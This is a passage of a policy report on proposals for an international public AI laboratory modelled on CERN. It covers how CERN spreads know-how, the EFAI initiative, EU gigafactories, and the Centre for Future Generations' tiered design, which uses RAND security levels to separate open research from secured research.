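| Switzerland | 22 | 95 |
| United States | 99 | 131 |
| United Kingdom | 42 | 61 |
| Germany | 112 | 110 |
| Italy | 105 | 52 |
| Portugal | 20 | 10 |
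| India | 16 | 5 |
| Greece | 14 | 3 |

Many people who left research went home, but some countries gained people overall while others lost them. The number of leavers in Switzerland was more than four times the number who were Swiss, while the number in Italy was half the number who were Italian. CERN did not cause all of this, because many of the Italians had already gone abroad for their doctorates. Still, a government that funds a CERN for AI in the hope that its researchers will return should expect some of them to settle near the laboratory or wherever the best jobs are.

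People who leave CERN mostly take general skills to industries that do not compete with it. A physicist who joins a bank, for example, can use her programming there but has little use for what she knows about particle detectors. Someone who leaves a frontier AI laboratory could join a company that trains models and use nearly everything she has learned, taking frontier know-how straight to the laboratory's rivals, including companies that are already ahead.

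### What suppliers learn

Companies that make unusual equipment for CERN may learn things they can use for other customers. A study described in AlphaGalileo's *New study highlights CERN’s socio-economic contributions as a global research hub* compared firms that won their first CERN order between 2016 and 2024 with similar firms that had never worked with CERN. Within five years of the order, the suppliers' stock of patents had grown by an average of 15 percent and their intangible assets (non-physical assets such as patents and software) by 63 percent, relative to the other firms. Turnover rose by 14 percent and employment by 13 percent.

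These results are consistent with suppliers learning from CERN, but they do not measure learning directly. CERN may choose suppliers that were about to grow anyway. Comparing them with similar firms removes part of this problem, but two firms can have similar accounts even if only one has the engineers to win the contract. Firms that received their first order in 2024 also have not yet had five years to show the effect.

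The patents show that know-how from an open laboratory does not always stay open. A patent makes an invention public but lets its owner stop others from using it, so a firm might learn something at CERN's expense and then charge everyone else for it. Whether this is a fault depends on what a government wants from the laboratory, and one that hopes to build up its own industry may be happy with it.

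Suppliers would probably do less to spread expertise from a CERN for AI than they do from CERN. The new lab would spend much of its money on chips and data centres, whose manufacturers already supply the largest AI companies and so would have little to learn from one more customer. Smaller firms that built its software or security systems might learn more. Start-ups could also spread expertise, but this route looks fairly limited at CERN. The same study identified investment deals by only 27 start-ups and spin-offs between 2008 and 2025.

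### What stays near Geneva

CERN builds and operates its own accelerators, and sharing expertise does not give another country one. Users help to design the experiments and analyse the data, and can spend a whole career in particle physics without learning how to run an accelerator. The engineers who know how have few other places to work on machines of that size. The career survey offers little evidence about where these engineers go, because it was sent mainly to the experiments' mailing lists.

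Some of the concentration was deliberate. CERN's Convention requires it to avoid, as far as it can, repeating research that its members' own laboratories are doing. According to Frazier, several member states went further and mothballed their national physics laboratories, moving the money and staff to CERN. This gave CERN the means to recruit experts from across the continent, but left those countries with fewer places to train their own accelerator builders.

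CERN's success made it harder to justify building rivals elsewhere. When American physicists wanted to expand Brookhaven National Laboratory in the early 1980s, The New York Times thought the plan too expensive and urged the United States to do more at CERN instead. In 1992, the House of Representatives voted to halt funding for the Superconducting Super Collider, a planned $5 billion American machine. CERN was working on a similar collider for nearly an eighth of the cost, and Frazier thinks this probably influenced the vote. By then, researchers at CERN believed that more leading American physicists were doing research in Europe than leading European physicists were in the United States.

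CERN has spread the skill of running experiments and analysing data to hundreds of institutes, while the skill of building the largest accelerators has become more concentrated. A CERN for AI could easily do the same, with researchers in every member country learning to test and adapt its models while only the staff at one site learned to train them. Having a single site is probably sensible for physics, since a second collider would cost billions and repeat many of the same measurements, but people who lose access to it have nowhere comparable to go.

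### The break with Russian institutes

Physicists at institutes in Russia and Belarus lost that access in 2024. Altmann and colleagues recount that CERN put collaborations with these institutes on hold after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. At the end of 2023, the CERN Council decided not to renew the cooperation agreements due to expire in 2024. CERN continued to cooperate, under restrictions, with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, Russia, which is an international organisation.

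CERN had not excluded a country's scientists in this way even during the Cold War. The one precedent was in 1993, when it excluded Serbia and Montenegro to comply with a binding UN Security Council decision. Altmann and colleagues consider the new decision a serious mistake. They argue that CERN has lost resources and know-how, and that some of the excluded physicists may now be motivated to do military research. They also report that many would refuse to return if CERN lifted the ban. Altmann and colleagues are committed opponents of scientific sanctions, and their predictions are hard to check so soon.

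The decision restricted access to tacit knowledge much more than access to published knowledge. A physicist in Moscow can still read CERN's papers, because CERN has a duty to publish regardless of who the readers are. But she can no longer join an experiment through her institute, so she has much less chance to pick up tacit knowledge. The ban applied to institutes rather than nationalities, which matters because people in the field move so much. Among respondents to the 2017 career survey who were still in particle physics, 69 were Russian, but only 52 lived in Russia.

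CERN had operated for almost seventy years before it first cut off a country's institutes without the UN telling it to. The members of an AI laboratory would probably have to decide whom to exclude before the laboratory opened.

### Whether the model transfers to AI

Frazier, an American legal scholar, doubts that governments could repeat CERN's success with AI. In his account, a small group of neighbouring countries with similar values founded CERN when enthusiasm for international institutions was unusually strong, and they agreed on its purpose. Its research had no obvious military use and little commercial value, so the countries gave up little by publishing the results and leaving scientists largely in charge.

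He argues that none of this is true of AI. Governments see it as a source of military and economic power, and many want to lead. When he was writing, South Korea aimed to be among the top three countries by 2027, France was paying to develop national champions, and the United States was denying China advanced chips and pressing the Netherlands and Japan to limit their own exports. Even close allies keep research from each other. American law, for example, bars Japanese nationals from sensitive US-sponsored research. Europe has since moved in the same direction. According to Altmann and colleagues, the European Commission's 2025 rearmament plan emphasises what AI could contribute to defensive and offensive military purposes.

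The AI laboratory's purpose would also be harder to settle than CERN's. Physicists know roughly what a collider is for, even if they argue about the size of the next one. An AI laboratory might only test models that companies submit, or it might also develop ways to make them safer. Frazier expects that every addition to its task could make some members less willing to take part. He thinks a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews research instead of carrying it out, would have a better chance.

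His argument is mainly about whether governments would set up such a laboratory and pay for it properly, but their rivalry could also limit the spread of know-how if they went ahead. They might keep their best people and data at home, leaving the laboratory with little frontier know-how to spread. Or they might contribute generously and then insist on secrecy.

The best reply is that CERN's founders partly created the lack of military value that Frazier treats as a condition for CERN. Nuclear physics was a dangerous field in 1953, eight years after Hiroshima. The founders chose the part of it that governments could safely share, limited the organisation to that part by treaty, and let each country keep its military secrets.

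This has some historical support. Kowarski, in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*, describes the organisation as the meeting of two efforts, by scientists looking for large equipment and by statesmen looking for areas of common interest. Seifert goes much further in a blog post, arguing that the United States supported the plan to bring West Germany into European science and to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, because a large laboratory without reactors would occupy physicists who might otherwise have worked on bombs. He calls his own account close to propaganda and a patchwork of inferences from about twenty hours of research, so it is weak evidence about American motives. The reply to Frazier does not depend on it, because the Convention itself shows that the founders separated open work from military work.

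Frazier accepts part of this reply. He writes that governments might be more willing to share data, computing power and experts with a laboratory that had a clear mission to study AI risks and had identified specific experiments, because they would have some assurance that no other member could put these resources to commercial or military use. He is also considering a body with many more members than CERN had at first. A smaller group, like the seven European countries now planning a joint laboratory, would have fewer disagreements to settle but also less money.

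It is still disputed whether AI has a part that founders could separate as cleanly. An accelerator for studying particles does not produce plutonium, and someone who can run it is far from able to build a bomb. But a cluster that trains a model for medical research could train one for cyberattacks the following month, with mostly the same staff. The founders could avoid this problem by not training frontier models at all, much as CERN does without reactors. Governments would then have less reason to object to open publication and visiting researchers, but the visitors would learn how to study frontier models rather than how to build them.

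## Proposals for an open public AI laboratory

Scientists made the four proposals closest to CERN's practice. They broadly agreed that a public laboratory should share its work, but some wanted researchers to work there temporarily and take their skills home, while others mainly wanted to give researchers a reason to stay in Europe.

### Four proposals from scientists

Marcus cared most about who would own the results. He argued that AI should be a public good, which implies publication, but he proposed no formal publication rule like the one in CERN's Convention and no terms of employment. He wanted to bring specialists together wherever they came from, so keeping researchers in Europe was not one of his aims.

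In 2018, CLAIRE (now CAIRNE) proposed combining a network of existing laboratories with a central hub whose computers would match those of the large technology companies. The hub would have no permanent scientific staff. Researchers would rotate through it, working there for limited periods and taking what they learned back to their home institutions. Rotation would spread tacit knowledge to many universities, but the hub would need permanent engineers who knew how to run its machines as scientists came and went.

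ELLIS began in the same year with an open letter from machine-learning researchers, who worried that American universities and companies were hiring Europe's best people. They wanted several governments to set up an institute with sites in different countries and good working conditions, mainly to keep expertise in Europe. The network that grew out of the letter also moves expertise around the continent, because its doctoral students have supervisors in two countries and usually spend at least six months away from their main institution.

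LAION, a German non-profit known for its open collections of training data, proposed the most open publication. Its petition of March 2023 asked governments in Europe, North America and elsewhere to pay for a shared facility with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips, which would train open-source models. Experts in machine learning and supercomputing would run it under the supervision of democratic institutions. The petition set no contract lengths. LAION wanted to reduce dependence on a few large companies and was not particularly concerned with keeping researchers in Europe. It made an exception to openness for the riskiest work, which would take place in safety laboratories with graded security levels, like those in biology.

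LAION's rule would give outsiders much more than CLAIRE's call for research that stops short of commercial products. To learn how to make a better model, though, outsiders would need the data, the code and an account of what failed, as well as the weights. CLAIRE's rotation would do more to spread unwritten skills. An open laboratory could adopt both policies, but it would have to persuade the governments funding it to train people for other employers and give the results to everyone.

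### The European Future AI Initiative

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which seven European governments launched in December 2026, is the plan closest to becoming a real laboratory. *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), the French presidency's press release, describes an open, non-profit laboratory for research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much computing power and engineering for a university. It says the European Commission supports the plan and will speed up the approvals.

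EFAI would consist of a consortium and a laboratory run as a non-profit European company. The governments are preparing the consortium as a European digital infrastructure consortium (EDIC), a legal body through which EU countries can run joint digital projects. It would pool computing capacity and own the laboratory. According to Libnanews, the laboratory would recruit its own researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start.

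The founders put the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion, including €800 million from private partners over five years. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* attributes the whole private contribution to the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the computing arm of a German retail group, but the Élysée names them only as two of the partners. Libnanews reports that the contribution combines money with computing time and engineering support, in proportions the founders have not published. The private share averages €160 million a year, but because some of it is not money, the laboratory may have much less than that to spend on salaries.

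The governments are also considering contributing 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. GPUs are the chips used for most AI training, and this amount is equivalent to about 11,400 of them running continuously.

How much these hours help spread know-how depends on how the governments supply them. A training run on 10,000 GPUs for 90 days would use 21.6 million GPU-hours, or just over a fifth of the yearly allowance. The laboratory could do one or two such runs a year and still have most of its time left for smaller experiments. But each run would need 10,000 GPUs at one site, all free for the same three months, and the founders have not said which sites will provide the hours. If the time came in small blocks on a dozen machines, researchers could test many ideas without learning how to rescue a failing large run.

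Contract lengths are apparently also undecided. If the laboratory employs 200 researchers on three-year contracts, about 67 will leave in a typical year once it is running steadily. If they have permanent posts and 5 percent leave annually, only ten will. Three-year contracts would do more to spread tacit knowledge. Permanent posts may fit better with the founders' aim of helping to "anchor" AI talent in Europe, although former staff who join a company in Munich or Warsaw are still in Europe. The two aims conflict mainly if the best job offers for departing researchers come from California.

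EFAI also differs from CERN in planning to recruit its own researchers, since most physicists who use CERN remain employed by their universities. If EFAI hired 200 people away from European universities, it could concentrate expertise within Europe even while strengthening Europe as a whole. Joint appointments would reduce this problem by letting researchers keep their students. An advisory committee is to help choose the laboratory's leaders, first research topics and rules for allocating public resources. It includes Bernhard Schölkopf, a Max Planck director who helped found ELLIS, and Piotr Sankowski, who runs the Polish research institute IDEAS. Both have good reason to want a laboratory that works with existing institutes rather than drawing away their researchers.

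The founders have promised open science, but they also want the laboratory to produce start-ups, and Libnanews notes that they have yet to explain how the two fit together. An investor will usually pay less for a company whose main method is free to use. The laboratory could settle the matter through its licences. A research-only licence would help universities but not small companies, while one that favoured European firms would spread know-how within Europe and restrict its use elsewhere. Letting anyone use the models for any purpose would come closest to the proposal in LAION's petition, and the American and Chinese leaders in AI would benefit too.

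### Computing centres, a virtual institute and an earlier plan

Like EFAI, the EU's planned "AI gigafactories" have been compared to CERN. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, given in Paris in 2025, von der Leyen said she wanted to replicate CERN's success with these very large computing centres, where researchers, entrepreneurs and investors could work together. The Commission invited bids for up to seven of them on 30 July 2026. *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports up to €10 billion in EU and national funding, which the Commission expects to attract at least €20 billion in private investment.

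A gigafactory has little in common with the laboratory that CLAIRE proposed. CLAIRE wanted the public to own and operate the infrastructure, whereas industry would lead the gigafactories. Public money should make up no more than 35 percent of the investment, according to Antena 3's *UE a lansat finanțarea de 30 de miliarde de euro pentru șapte*, a Romanian report based on Politico's coverage. CERN's users share a research programme, and its Convention requires it to publish the results. A gigafactory would instead sell or grant computing time to start-ups, large companies, universities and public authorities for their own projects. A company that trained a model there could presumably keep its methods secret.

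Gigafactories could still help know-how spread, because people who leave a public laboratory need chips to use what they learned. Antena 3 gives figures of 25,000 to 75,000 AI chips for each of the four smaller centres and 40,000 to 100,000 for each of the three larger ones. EFAI's allowance is equivalent to less than half of the smallest centre's chips. Former EFAI researchers starting a company might therefore find more computing power at a gigafactory than they had at the laboratory, if they could pay for it.

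They would have to wait, however, because the Commission expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and the centres should open within 18 months of signing their contracts. EFAI will therefore probably start on existing public machines. According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, a smaller centre must have at least as many of the most advanced chips in the first phase as Europe's most powerful AI factory has today, and must triple its capacity in the second. Money for the second phase is less certain. The Commission has allocated €1 billion so far and hopes for another €4 billion from an EU budget still under negotiation. Some members of the European Parliament and industry representatives also doubt that AI companies will want so much computing power, though a Commission official replied that demand already fills the existing machines.

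RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, is closer to a network. The European Commission's *Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (2025) calls it a virtual institute that brings together resources for developing AI and using it in science, such as in research on cancer treatments. In October 2026, the Commission added a scheme for companies and foundations to donate computing time, data, software, training or access to advanced models. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind among the first to make pledges. A biologist who receives access to a model learns what it can do for biology but very little about how its developer trained it. Courses taught by the developer's engineers could pass on more, if their employer let them discuss their own work.

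The Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission planned before EFAI, was a proposal for an actual laboratory. *Frontier AI initiative*, an analysis by the Centre for Future Generations, quotes the founders' ambition to make the laboratory the best-funded non-profit of its kind in the world, with competitive salaries and scientific freedom. In February 2026, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the funding, location and leadership were all undecided. The early research topics included AI agents and world models, which predict how a physical scene will change, and the founders hoped to attract top researchers and create new companies. EFAI shares so much of this plan, including its non-profit status and interest in world models, that it is probably a later form of the same project.

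CFG recommended teams of mixed nationalities and affiliations, and cited CERN as a precedent. But it also saw the laboratory as the right place for "security-sensitive and dual-use" (civilian and military) work. It would be hard to include researchers employed by outside universities in that work. If EFAI took on such work, it would need to restrict what visitors could see or take home, and would no longer be fully open.

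Germany is taking a different approach with some of its own money. SPRIND, its agency for breakthrough innovation, runs a €125 million competition for teams that want to build AI laboratories able to compete with those of the United States and China over the coming decade. In July, SPRIND (2026) announced ten teams, each of which could receive up to €26.5 million without giving up shares. The budget could not pay all ten the maximum, so SPRIND presumably expects to drop some. If only three succeed, Europe would still gain three organisations with experience of building advanced models, compared with one from a successful EFAI.

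| Scheme | What it would provide | Who would do the research | Know-how it could spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFAI | A laboratory with public computing time | Its own researchers | Published methods, plus tacit knowledge if staff rotate |
| Gigafactories | Up to seven large computing centres | Their users | Little directly, but trained people could work there |
| RAISE | Computing, data, models and training | Scientists at existing institutions | Mainly skill in applying AI to science |
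| SPRIND's competition | Up to €26.5 million for each team | Ten separate teams | Organisational ability, if several teams survive |

### Switzerland's place

Switzerland and France are CERN's two host countries, but only France is among EFAI's seven founders. Switzerland would have been a natural partner with relevant experience. In 2025, the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre released the language model Apertus, along with its weights, training code and data documentation. If Switzerland stayed outside, a European laboratory could end up relearning what engineers in Zurich and Lausanne already know.

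It is too early to call this exclusion, because the founders say that other countries can join the consortium, and Menna El-Assady, a researcher at ETH Zurich, sits on the advisory committee in a personal capacity. CFG had argued for including Swiss, British and Canadian partners in the Frontier AI Initiative because they could bring talent, money and infrastructure. Two of the ten teams in SPRIND's competition come from Switzerland and two from the United Kingdom, which shows that a public funder in the EU can work with such partners.

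Membership would matter less if EFAI published everything, because Swiss researchers could read its papers and download its models like anyone else. They would not be able to work beside its staff, however, unless it hired or hosted people from outside the member countries. They might also have no say in which projects received computing time. Russian institutes lost roughly the same things when CERN ended its cooperation with them, although nobody has shut Switzerland out on political grounds.

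### What a laboratory below the frontier can teach

EFAI is unlikely to train the world's most capable language models. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), in its paper on the Frontier AI Initiative, cited Epoch AI estimates that only organisations with billion-dollar budgets could train frontier models from 2027. CFG also said that development costs were growing 3.5-fold a year. If that continued for four years, costs would rise about 150-fold, while EFAI's planned contributions are fixed for five years. Costs may well grow more slowly, and each GPU-hour will provide more computation as chips improve, but the gap between EFAI's funding and the cost of frontier training is large. CFG estimated that its own design for a CERN for AI would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years.

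A laboratory with less money than that can still train people. An engineer who has kept a training run going on several thousand chips has learned skills that few universities can teach, even if the resulting model is a year behind the best. She can take those skills to a start-up, a government body that tests AI models or another public laboratory. The benefit would be greatest in countries that have able researchers but no large developer.

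The laboratory would need to publish something that is not already available. Chinese companies publish the weights of models that trail the leaders by months, so the weights of a weaker European model might attract few users. Full training records would be more useful, especially if they included the failed experiments that companies rarely describe. A university group could then see why one method worked and another did not, and avoid paying to repeat the failures.

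An open laboratory could publish only the algorithmic methods it knows, and trade-secret law limits what its hires from frontier companies could share. It could still discover some of those companies' secret methods independently and publish them, which would make them common knowledge. The laboratory and its readers might not know that a published method had been a company's secret, since the company would have no reason to confirm it.

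The exchange would also be one-sided, because companies at the frontier could combine everything the laboratory published with methods they kept to themselves. An open laboratory might therefore bring universities and smaller developers closer to one another but no closer to the leaders. Training a few hundred people a little below the frontier may not be enough to create another frontier developer, but it could still make European governments better at judging what AI companies tell them.

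### If the laboratory found something new

Supporters of EFAI can reply that it does not need to catch up with today's leaders, because it is meant to look for a different approach. Its planned work covers world models, new learning methods, simulation and tools for speeding up science. The leaders' experience with language models might be much less useful if one of these led to a better kind of AI. CFG makes a related argument that a non-profit, free from pressure to keep releasing products, can take risks that commercial laboratories avoid.

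This is the best argument for an open laboratory with a modest budget, and the Transformer gives it some support because the gain came from the idea. But the Transformer's inventors worked at Google, so large companies can also find new ideas. Several of them already work on world models, with far more chips than EFAI will have. A public laboratory would have to choose problems that companies neglect, and a committee of well-known scientists may find it hard to agree on which strange ideas deserve a year of computing time.

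EFAI would find it much harder to keep its promise of openness if its research succeeded than if it failed. Suppose its researchers found a way to train models with a tenth of the usual computing power. If they published it immediately, every developer could use it, but a company with 100,000 chips could apply it on a large scale while EFAI was still booking time on public machines. Know-how would spread to more organisations, yet the best European model might end up further behind than before. Something similar happened when Google's researchers published the Transformer in 2017 and OpenAI then based its GPT models on it.

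The governments that own the laboratory would then have a reason to delay publication. The Élysée presents EFAI as a way to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty, and a government with that aim may not want to give its best discovery to American and Chinese competitors. A year's delay could give a European company time to build on the discovery. But during that year, staff could not discuss their most important work with colleagues elsewhere, and anyone whose contract ended would leave with a valuable secret. The laboratory would also need much better protection against spies. CFG had already warned that the Frontier AI Initiative's research could make it a target for espionage and theft.

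The discovery might also leave the laboratory through a start-up. The founders of the Frontier AI Initiative intended to hand over promising projects once private investors could take them on, and EFAI's founders also hope for new companies. The researchers who understood the method best might then move to a private employer and stop publishing. The number of capable developers could rise by one, but the universities that had expected to share the results would get only what the laboratory had published before the company began.

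Governments could reduce these risks by agreeing on the publication rule before the laboratory had valuable results to withhold. EFAI's owners could write the rule into the laboratory's statutes and require every member country to approve a change, much as CERN's Convention does. But a rule without exceptions would be dangerous, because publishing a new method could make it much easier to build models that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The founders would probably want to allow delays for safety, as LAION did when it proposed secure laboratories for the riskiest work. They would then need a time limit and someone outside the laboratory to judge each request. Otherwise, a government could call any commercially valuable result too dangerous to publish.

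## Proposals that separate open research from secured research

A tiered laboratory tries to decide in advance which research to publish and which to guard, whereas EFAI's founders would have to decide what to do with a dangerous or valuable discovery after making it. CFG has worked out the tiered approach in the most detail, in *CERN for AI* (2024) and its 2025 blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*. How much know-how such a laboratory spread would depend on how much of its research was guarded and whether staff could keep that research separate from the open work.

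### Five levels of security

CFG borrows its security standards from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), which defines five security levels by the strongest attackers each would probably stop. The attackers' budgets below are for a single operation against one target.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
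| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and disloyal insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies on standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

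Insiders are an exception to the last column. They have much less money than a criminal group, but they are already in the building.

AI companies may not be far up this scale. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and that perhaps a few were starting on SL4. Companies do not publish this information, so the estimate is an informed guess, and it may already be out of date.

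RAND designed these levels to protect model weights, which a company can keep on a few guarded servers. Methods are harder to protect, because the same method may exist in code, in a chat message, on a whiteboard and in a dozen people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds five parallel levels for algorithmic insights, a broader term than algorithmic secrets. Level 3 requires formal rules for classifying information, a programme to detect disloyal insiders, and separate computer networks. Levels 4 and 5 could require isolated buildings, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. An organisation might need a government's help to reach these two levels.

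This framework is based on a literature scan and the judgements of 20 experts rather than a count of real thefts, so the exact line between two levels is debatable. But the experts' main worry, that staff reveal information in conversation, is consistent with Collins's finding that laser builders learned by visiting and telephoning one another.

### Two tiers and two tracks

In CFG's design, most research would take place in a lower tier at SL1 or SL2, including work on practical applications and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Companies could join as partners. An upper tier at SL3 or SL4 would hold some defensive work, such as automated cybersecurity, and models that had crossed set risk thresholds. It would also house a unit that collected reports of dangerous AI capabilities and warned the relevant authorities. CFG also wants SL3 protection for algorithmic improvements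 and SL4 measures for staff, such as occasional integrity tests.

CFG expects a project costing billions to attract attackers from the third and fourth rows of the table, yet its immediate priority is to protect the models at SL3, which by RAND's definition would not reliably stop a leading state agency. SL3 may be a reasonable start for a new laboratory, and CFG accepts that the upper tier may later need SL5 or that the laboratory may need a third tier. Reaching SL5 would be a large undertaking. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to do so in the United States. A European laboratory would presumably need similar help from several governments, which would first have to agree on whose security service vets the staff.

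The size of the upper tier would depend partly on other developers. CFG describes three scenarios:

- Open-source models keep up with the best closed ones. The laboratory builds on them instead of repeating the work, and spends its money on applications, safety and neglected research ideas.
- Evidence emerges that the next generation of models could help people make biological or other weapons. The laboratory trains its own closed models in the upper tier, while work on smaller models continues in the lower one.
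- The laboratory starts with open models and later moves its most capable work into the upper tier.

Open-weight models now trail the leading models by only months, so a laboratory that opened today would probably begin in the third scenario. CFG also sees a risk in the first scenario, because if the laboratory published its improvements to an open model, hostile groups could use them too.

The 2025 blueprint adds a second division, between research by outside partners and research by the laboratory's own teams. The outside track follows the model of ARPA, the American defence research agency. A programme director would choose an ambitious problem and give grants to universities and companies, whose researchers would keep their employers. For the in-house track, the laboratory would hire full-time teams and put them in one place. After a three-month trial, the laboratory's leaders would assign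 each programme to a tier and a track. The programme would then run for five to seven years, and at the end the laboratory would publish the main results or license them to companies.

Upper-tier programmes would almost always be in-house, with very little outside collaboration. Lower-tier programmes would mostly go to partners, but CFG would also keep some other work in-house, such as scaling up large general-purpose models. The partner track resembles CERN's system of visiting researchers and would leave tacit knowledge in universities across Europe. The skill of carrying out the largest training runs would stay with the in-house teams, even when their work was not especially dangerous.

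CFG also wants "systems engineers", technically trained staff who would follow many programmes and notice when one team's work could help another. It notes that DARPA (formerly ARPA) spent 7 to 9 percent of its research budget on such people in 2017. They would be very useful in an open laboratory, but in a tiered one they would have to share ideas between teams without revealing secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalisation, giving each person only the knowledge their job requires, as the central principle for protecting methods. The laboratory could give each tier its own systems engineers, but they would then miss some of the connections that CFG wants them to find.

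### Members and staff

CFG proposes grades of membership that match the tiers. Full members would vote and have access to the upper tier's models. Partial members would pay less and take part only in lower-security work, such as basic research and products that run in the cloud. The founders would include EU countries and their close economic partners, along with the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Universities and companies from other countries could join particular programmes under strict security rules.

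CERN has grades of membership too, but anyone can read its results. In CFG's design, a country's grade would also determine which results it could see. This would give governments a reason to pay for full membership, but the laboratory would have to trust every full member to keep its secrets. If all the countries CFG has in mind joined, 33 governments would have a claim to the most sensitive models. Under CFG's 2024 report, any government that wanted upper-tier research would first have to meet strict cybersecurity standards. The laboratory could further reduce the risk of leaks by letting governments use the models remotely instead of sending them copies.

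The blueprint also includes penalties for members that break the rules, for example by passing on technology without permission. They could lose their votes, then their access to sensitive technology, and finally their membership. Expulsion would stop a country from learning anything more, but its researchers would still know what they had already learned.

The blueprint limits programmes to five to seven years but sets no contract lengths for the people who work on them, so a researcher might leave after one programme or stay for thirty years. CFG expects scientists and engineers from member countries to take techniques back to their home institutions, and it suggests that companies could contribute staff in return for some of the intellectual property. But it proposes no rule like CLAIRE's, under which the central hub would have no permanent scientists. The laboratory's staffing decisions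 would therefore largely determine how much tacit knowledge it spread.

CFG is more definite about whom the laboratory should be free to hire. It recommends setting up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body for research partnerships between governments and companies. It prefers this to a treaty organisation like CERN because treaties take years, whereas EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, started work ten months after it was proposed. A Joint Undertaking can also pay competitive salaries and hire from anywhere. EuroHPC chose to adopt nationality requirements and other restrictions, and EU auditors found that it had only 36 staff in 2023. According to the auditors' report, EuroHPC attributed this to a shortage of administrators and rare specialists, so the nationality rules may not have been the main problem. CFG still thinks its laboratory must avoid such rules.

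Free hiring would help bring frontier know-how into Europe, but it is hard to reconcile with the upper tier. CFG expects the laboratory may need widespread security clearances if AI becomes dangerous enough, and governments usually find it easier to clear their own citizens. Suppose the laboratory hires an engineer from Brazil for an open programme that moves to the upper tier three years later. If she cannot get clearance, the team loses her skills just as its work becomes more important, and she may take them to a company with simpler rules.

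### What leaves the laboratory and what stays

CFG wants a single hub for researchers and one to five separate sites for the computers. It argues that skilled people are too scarce to spread out, and that they learn faster when they work close together, as they do in Silicon Valley. It responds to the objection that one city would get everything by arguing that the benefits would still spread. Universities could read the open research and use the laboratory's data, while companies could pay for remote access to its closed models. CFG's article for the Commission adds that countries and companies that had invested would receive dividends.

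This answer works well for money and useful products but less well for know-how, because using a model remotely doesn't teach anyone how to train one. The laboratory could share its work in several ways, which would give recipients quite different abilities.

| What the laboratory shares | What the recipient can do | Whether the laboratory can take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access to a model | Use it on the laboratory's terms | Yes, by closing the account |
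| Weights under licence | Run and adapt the model | By contract, though copies may survive |
| Published weights | Run and adapt the model, with no further permission | No |
| Published methods and data | Build better models, given chips and skilled staff | No |
| A few years in an in-house team | Help another organisation to build models | No |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also distinguish stolen weights from stolen methods, and conclude that some methods are more valuable than any single model. A government that wants a European AI industry may likewise gain more from published methods and returning staff than from years of cheap remote access.

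Under CFG's plan, the laboratory would share less as its models became more capable. At first, it would publish their weights. Once that became too dangerous, it would license the weights to approved companies that helped to pay for its programmes. Models that posed extreme risks would stay on the laboratory's own machines, and customers would send them requests. If AI continues to improve, the laboratory would move steadily up the table, from releases it cannot reverse to access it can withdraw. It would therefore do most to spread know-how in its early years, when it would probably be furthest behind the frontier.

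CFG can reply that the lower tier would keep publishing. It wants at least a quarter of the laboratory's staff spending and computing power to go to basic research on how AI works and how to make it reliable, much of which should be safe to share. The upper tier's methods will also lose value over time, so the laboratory could publish them after a few years. A fixed date for reviewing each secret would help, because the people who guard secrets are rarely penalized for keeping them too long.

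### A laboratory for safety research alone

Some proposals try to avoid the problem by leaving out the development of frontier models. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe an AI Safety Project, which they compare with CERN and ITER. It would bring together leading researchers and engineers to work on reducing the risks of AI, and give them computing power and access to advanced models. It might also work alongside similar efforts in companies. It seems such a laboratory could be much more open than CFG's, because it would spread the skill of testing and controlling models rather than building them.

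Chatham House points out that a safety laboratory would probably not control the most capable systems, so it would depend on companies to share them, along with training data and design details. Companies have promised outside researchers some access, but these promises are voluntary. Governments could instead require companies to share the information, as they do for safety in the aerospace industry. Chatham House also thinks that interpretability research may not need the newest models, and that a six-month-old model may be good enough for studying how models reason.

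Better access would create a different problem. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all shared details of their training methods with the laboratory, its staff might end up knowing more about the whole field than the staff of any one company. The laboratory would be one of the few places where anyone could compare the three companies' methods, and a single thief there could steal all of them. Chatham House also warns that testing may require the ability to copy a model, which could let the model spread before anyone has tested it properly. The best remedy is to let researchers run their experiments on each company's own machines, although the company could then see what they were looking for.

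The laboratory might also weaken safety work elsewhere. Ho and colleagues doubt that it is worth taking safety researchers away from frontier companies. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which would have lost staff to the project, so they had some stake in the question. But Chatham House, which does not build AI, has the same concern. Researchers who sit near the people training a model may notice dangers that visitors would miss. They also pick up tacit knowledge about how frontier models behave, which would slowly go out of date after they moved to a public laboratory.

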